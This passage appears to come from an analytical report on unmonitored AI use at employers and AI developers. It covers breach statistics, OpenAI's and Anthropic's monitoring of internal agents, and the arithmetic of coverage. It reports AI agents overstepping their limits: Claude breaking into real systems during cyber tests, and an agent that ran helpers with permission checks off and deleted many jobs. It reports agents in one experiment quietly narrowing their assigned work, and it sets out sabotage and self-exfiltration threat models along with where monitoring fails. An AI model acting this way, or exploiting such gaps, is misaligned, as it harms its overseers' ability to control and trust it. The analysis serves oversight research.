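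Of the organisations surveyed, 20% reported a breach involving unsanctioned AI, 69% reported none and 11% were unsure. IBM presents the 20% as breaches "due to" such incidents, but the survey question was only whether the organisation had experienced "a security incident involving shadow AI". A respondent could answer yes even if the AI tool had played little or perhaps no part in the breach.

Only 37% of the organisations had policies to manage AI or detect unsanctioned use, and 34% of those regularly audited for it, which is about one organisation in eight overall. Many of the 69% who answered no were therefore not checking regularly, and IBM notes that unsanctioned AI often stays undetected because organisations don't look for it.

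The study's most quoted figure, $670,000, is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organisations with high levels of unsanctioned AI ($4.74 million) and at those with low levels or none ($4.07 million). IBM grouped organisations by how much unsanctioned AI they had, so the figure doesn't compare breaches that involved it with breaches that did not. Breaches that did involve it cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches.

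IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) give the figures relevant to unsanctioned use.

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations reporting an incident that involved unsanctioned AI | 20% | 43% |
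| Average cost of those breaches | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations without policies to manage AI or detect unsanctioned use | 63% | 68% |

Security Management gives the 2026 average for all breaches as $6 million, but IBM's press release uses that figure for AI-enabled attacks.

The averages for all breaches include those that involved unsanctioned AI, so comparing against them understates the difference. If each organisation counts equally, the remaining breaches cost about $4.39 million on average in the 2025 edition and $4.69 million in the 2026 edition. On that basis, the gap between the two groups grew from about $240,000 to $700,000. The $700,000 gap happens to be close to the widely quoted $670,000 but measures something else.

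The share of organisations reporting an incident more than doubled in a year. AI use at work was growing quickly over much of the same period, so one would expect more incidents. But each edition studies a different set of organisations, and security teams may have become better at recognising AI use when they investigate a breach. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

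### Why the cost gap does not show cause

Organisations with a lot of unsanctioned AI probably differ from the others in ways that affect breach costs. Location alone could have a large effect. In the 2025 edition, American organisations made up 11% of the sample and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million, which implies an average of about $3.73 million for the rest. If the American share of the group with high levels of unsanctioned AI were ten percentage points higher than that of the other group, that would produce a gap of about $650,000 even if unsanctioned AI added nothing to the cost of a breach.

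The report does not rule this out. IBM warns that it cannot determine how much of the results are explained by factors it left out, and that margins of error do not apply because the sample was not scientific. Generally weak security could have a similar effect, since a company that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also know little about its other software.

The investigation itself is another possible cause. IBM's costs include forensic work, and an organisation that pays for a long investigation is more likely to discover that someone had been using a personal chatbot account. Investigators would then find unsanctioned AI more often in expensive breaches, even if it hadn't made them expensive. IBM attributes the higher cost to slower detection and containment, but these breaches took only six days longer (247 against 241). Unsanctioned AI may well raise the cost of a breach,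 because investigators have to reconstruct without a log what left the organisation, as in the New South Wales case, but the study can't show by how much.

The study also can't show whether unsanctioned AI makes a breach more likely, because every organisation in the sample had already had one. To estimate the added risk, a researcher would need to know how much unsanctioned AI was in use at similar organisations that had not been breached, and the surveys suggest there was plenty.

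### What goes undiscovered

Incident reports contain only the use that somebody discovered, recognised as AI use and disclosed. Both government agencies had software that detected the uploads. If the Australian contractor had photographed the spreadsheet with a private phone and sent the pictures to ChatGPT, that software would probably have missed it. The authority had to report the breach to the state's privacy commissioner because the file held personal information, whereas a company whose engineer uploads its own source code can often choose not to disclose it.

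Most incidents that surface are leaks and break-ins, because security teams look for those. If the insurance analyst's chatbot misreads the client file and she copies the mistake into her report, it will look like her own error to a colleague who finds it a year later, and is unlikely to be counted as an AI incident. The 2025 edition of IBM's study also left out breaches of fewer than 2,960 records, so the New South Wales breach, measured by the number of people affected, would have been too small to include.

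Incident counts can rank employers in the wrong order. Suppose staff at one company make 100 risky uploads in a year and its security team catches 30% of them, while staff at another make 200 and its team catches 10%. The first company records 30 incidents and the second records 20, although the second had twice as many risky uploads. IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes, which probably detect more of what their staff do than the average employer does.

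## What AI developers disclose about use outside their monitoring

Most employers disclose AI use outside their monitoring only after it has caused an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published general accounts of how they monitor AI use by their own staff. GovAI, an organisation that researches AI governance, knew of no other company that had done so when it published *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

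Monitoring gaps at AI developers matter because of what their staff work on. The insurance company may lose control of a client's file if it can't see its analyst's ChatGPT session, but an AI developer that can't see what an agent does on its research systems could miss a model that undermines safety research or poisons the training data of later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses both of these, among other dangers, and its estimate of the risk depends partly on how much the company's monitoring covers.

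Staff at AI developers also get the strongest models first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Some models never leave the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic has an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

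Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have rejected a year earlier.

### OpenAI's coding traffic

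In March 2026 OpenAI described its monitoring system in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what the user or the company wants, such as working around a security restriction to finish a task. The monitor is a language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

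According to IT Brief UK, the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, or complete records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious problems such as a model scheming against the company.

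OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The remainder, less than 0.1%, came mainly from "bespoke or local setups", and the company said it was working to close the gap. These setups resemble the homemade scripts and locally run programs that other employers find hard to detect. OpenAI didn't describe them as violations, and a researcher may have good reasons to build an unusual setup for an experiment, so this was probably approved work that the monitor did not yet cover.

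The 99.9% figure also covers only coding traffic that OpenAI can count. If an employee used her own phone to ask a rival's chatbot about a research problem, that use would appear in neither the monitored share nor the unmonitored 0.1%. The unmonitored share may not be small in absolute terms, since 0.1% of tens of millions of trajectories would be tens of thousands.

A monitor built on the same model as the agents might also fail to report them. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors, including older models, over each trajectory, but this does not help with unmonitored work.

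### Anthropic's monitoring from February to August

Anthropic published three assessments of its own risks in 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) listed automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code among its safeguards. In offline monitoring, software reviews records of an agent's actions after they happen, so it cannot stop them. The report also listed monitoring of pull requests (proposed code changes), security monitoring, and informal checks by staff as they work with the model. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding, generating data and other agent tasks. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".

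By April, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could take most of the actions that worried the company, but it had no permission to manage access controls. In its April update, Anthropic still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It also hoped to extend its internal monitoring, which then centred on coding agents.

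The August Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, gives much more detail. Anthropic ran two monitors over the AI use of most internal staff. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, read only the model's responses, while the other, based on the newer Opus 4.8, also read the prompts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's description of this system in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same sampling rates.

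| Internal traffic | What the monitor read | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from the most common agent programs | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls from the most common coding agents that might have a real impact | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
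| All traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

The Opus 4.8 monitor also read anything the other monitor flagged. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent programs reached the Opus 4.8 monitor at some point.

The 0.2% rate applied to tool use outside the most common coding agents, so it probably covered many of the scripts and agents that staff build for themselves. The use that OpenAI did not monitor also came mainly from unusual set-ups. Both companies monitor their standard tools most closely, which makes sense because most of the work happens there. But researchers may try the least familiar things in unusual set-ups.

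If Anthropic keeps a conversation that its monitor skipped, someone can still read it later, so a low sampling rate does not by itself mean low oversight coverage. Anthropic also left some non-coding use out of its offline monitoring, but logged most of that use. The sampling rate matters more for how soon the company notices a problem. If the monitor picked each request independently at a rate of 0.2%, it would read at least one request from about 18% of 100-request tasks and about 86% of 1,000-request tasks.

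Even when the monitor reads a transcript, nobody may act on it. A second stage filters the alerts, and researchers review around 50 trajectories a week by hand. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems that the monitor had caught. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks probing the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has fixed some of them but acknowledges that other gaps remain, which it describes only in an unredacted version of the report.

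Two weeks after the August report, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use with its frontier models. That is a large change from its position in July, but "most" leaves the exact share unclear. The sampling rates in the table may no longer apply.

### The agent that deleted jobs

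In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, neither Anthropic's logging nor its offline monitoring covered this employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were also outside the monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that people and agents had set to run on the cluster.

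Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletion. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. A log of the agent's reasoning and commands could have shown which jobs it had identified as its own. Without a log, Anthropic has to infer the agent's intention from the damage, much as the New South Wales agency had to reconstruct what its contractor had uploaded.

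Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the employee broke a rule. Anthropic lists the case among failures of its own safety processes, and the dangerous setting came from instructions that nobody had updated. In its August announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, which also suggests a mistake. The use was therefore probably sanctioned, but the company could see it no better than a session on a personal account.

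The August report describes new blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. These controls can work even without logs because they stop the action. But at the time of the report, offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on clusters with very sensitive resources.

This case also makes any comparison with OpenAI's 99.9% harder. A single employee's use is presumably a tiny share of Anthropic's traffic and would barely change a company-wide figure, but the agents were working on a cluster where a mistake could do unusual harm.

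### Approved work that checks missed

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* singles out a different failure as the most serious in the August report. Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to talk to its models and give feedback for training. It also runs classifiers, programs meant to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. The blocking classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

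This was a configuration error, not unsanctioned use. The contractors were using a system Anthropic had provided for work it had assigned. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the cause was a setting intended for internal testing, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no list of suspicious conversations to check. The February report did not cover the contractors' conversations.

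However, Anthropic had kept transcripts of the conversations. After finding the error, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them and checked the 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate safety tests. It found no evidence of concerning misuse, though the strength of that finding depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed among so many. Anthropic could at least search these conversations, which it could not do for the agent that deleted the jobs. It also retroactively raised its February rating for the risk of known kinds of biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low".

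Evaluations, which test what a model can do, were another gap in monitoring. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

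Anthropic largely accepts this. It wrote that its work on monitoring internal agents had not covered evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had approved the tests but not the model's actions.

ai.rud.is states that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%. That may be true of the three incidents from 30 July. It is unlikely to be true of another incident that the blog counts among them, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran that test itself in late July. Its conversations with the model were not Anthropic's internal use. The 0.2% figure is a sound description of one category of traffic, but a weaker explanation of why Anthropic missed these events.

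Even in approved AI work, a problem can go unnoticed because nobody reads the record of it in time. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes an experiment, approved by Anthropic, in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about inventing new methods, decided only to refine existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The researchers were relying on automatic scores, which looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

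### Rivals' models inside AI companies

Staff at AI developers also work with models from competing companies. In 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude and said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' models is standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

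A supplier can object to a use of its tool that an employer has approved, so this dispute is not in itself a sign of shadow AI inside AI companies, although it is sometimes taken as one. OpenAI had been reaching Claude through its own developer access, so its staff were apparently using a tool their employer had provided. Oversight at OpenAI depends on whether OpenAI approved the use, so Anthropic's objection did not make it unsanctioned in that sense. It would have become unsanctioned if an engineer had continued through a personal account after OpenAI told staff to stop, but there is no good public evidence that this happened.

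The practice evidently continued after 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic expected some other frontier AI developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that it knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use. Mowshowitz writes that competitors use Claude to advance their own AI development even though the terms forbid it. One of the eight dangers in Anthropic's August report is a model that undermines research at another AI developer.

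Neither company can easily watch for this alone. When an OpenAI engineer uses Claude, Anthropic receives the conversation but cannot see what the code does inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI can examine the code but may not have the conversation unless it keeps its own log. An employer that lets staff use a rival's coding agent can solve this by routing that use through a company account and recording it, as other businesses do with Claude or ChatGPT.

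### How little is known about rule-breaking

The clearest documented case of people using an AI developer's models without permission involved contractors. In April 2026, ai.rud.is reports, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected customers. They could access the model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get access to customer data or to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

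Mowshowitz says that Anthropic had logs of what the contractors did with the key and reviewed them, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons. The company therefore had a record of this forbidden use but none of the employee's agents, which it had apparently allowed. An AI developer hosts its own models, so it can often see misuse of them that another employer would miss, but it loses this advantage when staff use another company's model.

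There is much less public evidence about employees who break the rules. OpenAI's coverage figure and Anthropic's sampling rates leave out personal accounts, rivals' chatbots and unapproved agents on employees' own devices. Surveys of workers in other industries don't fill this gap because they don't report separate results for AI developers.

Unsanctioned use may be less common at AI developers than elsewhere, because their staff have free access to some of the best models, often before anyone else, and many understand why monitoring matters. But these staff are also unusually capable of building their own agents, and may want a rival's model when it does a particular task better. Surveys of other workplaces found that people keep using personal tools after their employer supplies an approved one. It would be surprising if no employee at a large AI developer had ever used an unapproved tool,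 but nobody outside these companies can say whether this is common.

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that approved use can escape their monitoring. This alone can leave serious events unexplained, as it did with the deleted jobs. But neither their disclosures nor stories about unlogged agents or missing filters are evidence that their staff routinely evade the rules.

### What GovAI asks companies to report

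GovAI asks AI companies to report what fraction of use they monitor for each type of internal deployment. A single company-wide percentage can hide a gap in a small but sensitive area, such as agents on a research cluster. Separate figures for standard coding agents, home-built agents, evaluations and contractors' work would make such gaps easier to see.

Anthropic's August rates come close to this, but readers would also need to know how much traffic falls into each category. Suppose all traffic were either potentially impactful calls from common coding agents, sampled at 25%, or other tool use, sampled at 0.2%. If the coding-agent calls made up 90% of traffic, the Opus 4.8 monitor would read about 23% of the total. If they made up 10%, it would read less than 3%. OpenAI gives an overall share for coding, but that figure isn't broken down by type of set-up and doesn't cover other work.

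Outsiders also need to know how well each company's offline monitoring works, and GovAI argues that they cannot judge this from what the two have published. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had independently reported, but employees may notice only the obvious ones. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged transcripts of simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person. The second-stage results in the August report appear to answer part of that criticism. They also show that GovAI was right to ask, because in some cases the filter discarded many true alarms.

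Anthropic has a broader goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". As quoted by Mowshowitz, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff and models. It intends to do this by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research, and Mowshowitz judges that it is not yet close. Such logs would cover more than conversations with Anthropic's own models. If an employee wrote training code with a rival's chatbot at home, the logs could still record the change when it entered the company's systems, but not how the employee had produced it.

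## What missing records do to logs, monitoring and safety claims

Companies report how much AI use their monitoring covers, as OpenAI did with its 99.9% figure, but the share of incidents it catches is more useful. If incidents are equally common in covered and uncovered use, that share is the fraction of use covered multiplied by the fraction of incidents caught within covered use. For example, a company that monitors 80% of use and catches 90% of the incidents there catches 72% of all incidents.

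But uncovered use may be riskier. Suppose it produces five times as many incidents for the same amount of use. For every 0.8 incidents in covered use, there is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 incident in uncovered use. Only 0.8/1.8 of all incidents, or 44%, happen where the monitor can catch them. It catches 90% of those, which is 40% of the total. If uncovered use is r times as risky as covered use, the general formula is

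share of incidents caught = cd ÷ (c + r(1 − c))

| Risk of uncovered use compared with covered use | 80% coverage, monitor catches 90% | 80% coverage, monitor catches everything | 95% coverage, monitor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Equal | 72% | 80% | 86% |
| Five times | 40% | 44% | 71% |
| Ten times | 26% | 29% | 59% |

An employer gains far more from extending coverage than from improving its monitor when uncovered use is riskier, but a better monitor can help more if that use is mostly harmless.

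There is reason to expect monitoring gaps in sensitive work. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that a monitor checked Claude Code sessions for more than 90% of its employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they used Claude Code with user data and the monitor could not yet protect that data's privacy well enough. The reason was legitimate and the use was approved, but it left some work with private data unmonitored.

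The monitor's catch rate, d, is also harder to establish than a single test result suggests. Anthropic's monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and shell commands, and each time it also read the session's earlier actions, so it could catch a harmful action by sampling that action or any later one. With independent sampling at 10%, it would read the last action of a session 10% of the time, but an action followed by nine others 65% of the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended raising the 10% to nearly 100%.

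The monitor then had to detect the problem. In one test it flagged 91% of 187 simulated attacks. In real use it flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model filtered these for false alarms, and a researcher read around 20 transcripts. The overall catch rate is the product of the catch rates at each step, and as of February Anthropic had tested only the monitor.

### The denominator problem

An employer can calculate logging coverage only for the AI use it knows about. If it knows of 1,000 sessions a day and logs 950, it reports 95% coverage. But if staff run another 400 sessions a day on their phones and through private accounts, true coverage is 950 out of 1,400, or 68%.

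The reported figure can also move in the wrong direction. If the security team discovers 200 of the hidden sessions, reported coverage falls to 79%, although the employer now knows more. If the employer instead blocks the 50 known but unlogged sessions and the staff involved switch to their phones, reported coverage rises to 100% while true coverage stays at 68%. A manager whose bonus depends on the reported figure would have a reason not to look for hidden use.

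Incident rates also depend on which incidents and runs are counted. After Anthropic found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Rep. Casar's office wrote to ask what period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether the company could affirm that there had been no other incidents. Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. Mowshowitz describes the 141,006 as runs in which the model had unintended internet access, whereas the letter describes them as runs that Anthropic reviewed. If many of the reviewed runs had no working internet connection, the rate among runs where a break-in was possible would be higher.

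Even a correct rate from one kind of use may poorly predict what happens in another. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately on and normal safeguards off. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten of those runs, or about one in twelve. The gap between one in twelve and one in 47,000 probably has more to do with the tasks and safeguards than with the models' general tendencies.

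### What a clean record shows

A log with no incidents puts an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose each monitored session has the same independent probability p of an incident, and the monitor would catch any that occurred. The chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a clean record would be less than 5% likely if the true rate were higher than about 3/n. An employer with 3,000 clean sessions can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

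If the monitor catches only 90% of incidents, the limit rises slightly, to about one in 900, but it still applies only to monitored sessions. If monitoring covered 80% of sessions, the same employer would have another 750 that nobody monitored. If those were five times as risky, an incident rate of one in 200 among them, or nearly four unseen incidents, would still be consistent with the employer's clean record.

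OpenAI found no real case of the most serious kind in tens of millions of monitored trajectories. Assuming ten million trajectories, the true rate could be as high as about three in ten million. This is strong evidence about ordinary coding work if the monitor would recognise such a case. But the trajectories are not fully independent, because the same few models produce them. A fault that appears only in one unusual type of task could be absent from millions of ordinary sessions.

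The same reasoning applies to tests of the monitor. In one of Anthropic's tests, the monitor caught all 37 simulated attacks, and in another it caught all five attacks that researchers had written into real transcripts. Catching all 37 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 8%. The 3/n approximation is too rough for five cases, where the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45%.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. But for use outside the company, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report strange behaviour. Public use is therefore evidence about the kinds of incident that someone would notice and report. It is reasonable support for a claim about major incidents, since the people affected would probably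 complain, but very weak evidence about a subtle error in somebody's research code.

### What an employer cannot do without a log

Suppose a client complains that the insurance analyst's report gives the wrong date for an operation. With a log of her session, her employer could find out whether the model misread the file or she copied the date incorrectly. If the model misread it, the employer could look for the same mistake in reports that other analysts wrote using the model. Without the log, the employer can correct this report but has little idea which others to check.

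Missing sessions also make the remaining logs less useful. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful enough. An employer that logs half the steps of such an attack may see only innocent-looking requests.

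After a failure, operators of critical infrastructure have to explain what happened, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that unsanctioned AI use weakens their ability to do so. An operator could have every required policy and still be unable to show how an engineer reached a decision. The managers the researchers interviewed had seen no major incident, so this remains a prediction, but it is plausible because the problem would become visible only during an investigation.

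Agents act under their users' names, so it is also hard to tell who did something. If the file server shows that the analyst deleted a folder, her employer could look for signs of an agent, such as 300 deletions in two seconds. But an agent can also work slowly, and a person can delete files that fast with an ordinary script. The analyst may get the blame for something the agent did, and someone who deleted the folder deliberately could blame an agent. Canale and Soulis list a loss of accountability "when no one can say which agent did what" among the risks of unapproved agents.

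An employer without logs can still estimate how many of its staff use unapproved AI tools. Suppose web traffic identifies 200 such people, a review of app permissions identifies 150, and 60 are on both lists. The traffic list then includes 40% of the people on the permissions list. If the two lists are independent, it also includes about 40% of all the staff who use unapproved tools, so the total is about 500. In practice, someone who works on a private phone will probably be missing from both lists, so 500 is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate also doesn't show how much these people use AI or what they use it for.

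Some safety claims can't be checked without knowing what work staff delegate to AI. In February Anthropic argued that Claude could do only limited damage by deliberately performing badly on safety research, partly because no critical part of the work commonly relied on Claude alone without frequent human review. METR recommended a broad analysis of how people at Anthropic use AI and what opportunities for sabotage this creates. If researchers delegated some work outside the logs, such an analysis would understate how much the company depended on AI.

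An employer has to find a tool before it can stop people using it. The employer can withdraw an approved tool by closing accounts and cancelling keys. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "once we get Copilot in, we'll get rid of people's subscriptions". That works for subscriptions on expense claims, but not for those that staff pay for themselves. By contrast, AI developers can cut off access to their own models at the server, even when they don't know who is using them.

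### Safety arguments that rest on coverage

Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6 does not depend on complete monitoring. The company considered eight ways sabotage by the model could lead to a catastrophe. For several, it argued that the model would have to misbehave more than once, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would lead staff to search for the rest.

The arithmetic supports this argument when the attempts are independent. If monitoring catches 40% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one of five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Even a 10% catch rate gives a 41% chance. But if all five happen in the same unmonitored setting, the chance of catching any of them is zero, however good the monitoring is elsewhere. The agents in the case of the deleted jobs, for example, all ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. An argument from repeated attempts therefore works only if the gaps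 are scattered, and the known gaps at AI developers tend to cluster around particular people, systems and tools.

One of the eight dangers is a model that keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak protection against this, because even one successful launch could have serious consequences. If monitoring misses the first attempt, there may not be another to detect.

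The report also listed assumptions that would put its conclusion in doubt if they stopped being true. One was that many forms of monitoring let staff see what the model does. Anthropic gave an example of how this could fail: a deployment where one of the eight dangers clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful visibility. Another was that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence important decisions.

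The report made no equivalent assumption about rival AI companies, and METR objected to this in March when it reviewed a revised version. It wanted Anthropic to state explicitly that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale in a way that might give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it has at Anthropic, for example because that developer has less thorough safeguards. METR cited Anthropic's summer 2025 report as a precedent.

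A rival's use of Claude lies outside Anthropic's monitoring, and r in the coverage formula could be well above one. Anthropic's measurements of its own staff's use help little in estimating the risk from a rival's use. Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking this risk was small: Claude showed no consistent tendency towards sabotage, the rival's own staff would have a fairly good chance of noticing a problem, and Anthropic's terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing frontier models. The company called the last a weak protection and acknowledged that privacy limits its ability to enforce the rule.

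Anthropic rated monitoring by rival AI developers as a moderate protection and monitoring by governments as a weak one, although it gave almost the same reasoning for both, in nearly the same words. AI developers may well watch their agents more closely than a ministry would, but Anthropic did not give that explanation in the public version, which redacts part of the discussion of rivals.

METR called the missing assumption a significant issue, but agreed that the danger from sabotage at other developers was small and accepted Anthropic's rating of the overall risk. It warned that the case for this conclusion would be substantially weaker if the assumption proved false. Making an assumption explicit lets people check it and notice when it changes.

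METR (2025) had asked for something similar in its review of Anthropic's earlier report. It gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers at the time. Any employer could write such a list. For example, a security team can test the claim that "all agents on our most sensitive systems run through monitored tools", which would have been false at Anthropic in July 2026.

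### How unrecorded software could accumulate

The scripts and automations that agents leave behind can widen these gaps. In Canale and Soulis's model, the number of scripts and automations grows without limit if existing ones create new ones (at rate σφ) faster than the organisation retires them (at rate δ).

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with an organisation where each person with an unapproved agent creates half an item a month. Adoption starts at zero and reaches about 70% of employees after a year. At a monthly retirement rate of 15%, the stock settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − σφ) items per employee. This equals the ten mentioned earlier if σφ is 0.10, meaning that every 100 existing items produce ten new ones a month without anyone asking for them.

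With a retirement rate of 5%, the organisation loses five of every 100 items a month and gains ten. The stock then grows by 5% a month even if employees create nothing further, and doubles about every 14 months. Starting from zero, the model gives these results:

| Months since adoption began | Items per employee, 5% retired monthly | Items per employee, 15% retired monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
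| 24 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 36 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 112 | 9.1 |

After a year the two organisations look similar. A security team that found two or three scripts per employee could not tell from that number which retirement rate its organisation had, especially if it had missed some scripts. By the time the difference was obvious, the organisation with the lower rate would have several times as many scripts to remove.

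Poor records also make it harder to raise the retirement rate. Suppose staff abandon 5% of items a month unprompted, and the employer wants to reach 15% by removing others. If it could find every item, it would have to remove 10% of them each month. Snyk estimates that security programmes detect a third of an organisation's AI footprint. If the employer could find only that share, it would have to remove 30% of the items it found each month.

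All of this depends on σ, the unmeasured rate at which agentic items create others. If one item in five is agentic, a σφ of 0.10 means each agentic item creates a new item every two months. That seems high for ordinary office automations. A script that summarises the day's email every night calls a model but creates no new software. Canale and Soulis cite evidence that agents increasingly act on other systems, with tools that change something rising from 27% to 65% of MCP server use in little more than a year. But they acknowledge this does not show that the results create further items.

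They also do not claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. Real growth would run into limits that the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and a shortage of useful tasks, so the figure of 112 items per employee is not a forecast. The model's bounded case is more credible. In that case, agents leave an organisation with many more unrecorded tools than before, and the number then levels off.

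### The case that gaps matter less

Much uncovered use may be harmless. The Australian managers mostly described staff who drafted documents, looked up regulations or summarised reports. One told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that the incidents so far were "real benign stuff", and another said that the most sensitive systems were "quite locked down" and limited to a few well-trained people. If uncovered use is a fifth as risky as covered use, monitoring that covers 80% of use and catches 90% of the incidents within it would catch 86% of all incidents.

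This evidence is limited because the managers could judge only the incidents they had found. Some of those incidents were less benign. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings and commercially confidential material to public tools, and one organisation reported a privacy breach involving personal information in code. Still, many people use unapproved tools for the same dull tasks that their colleagues do in approved ones, so it would be wrong to assume that they use them mainly for their riskiest work.

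A stronger argument is that other protections still apply to an AI agent whose activity isn't logged. Anthropic requires a person to review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, regardless of who or what wrote it. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy a model's weights out of the company's systems, and access to the weights requires a second employee's approval. Company devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.

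In the example where monitoring caught 40% of incidents, it missed 60 out of every 100. If access controls, code review and network limits stopped 80% of incidents before they did harm, equally in monitored and unmonitored use, only 12 would both go ahead and escape the monitor. An employer with strong controls could therefore be safer than one with weak controls, even if its monitoring covered less of its AI use.

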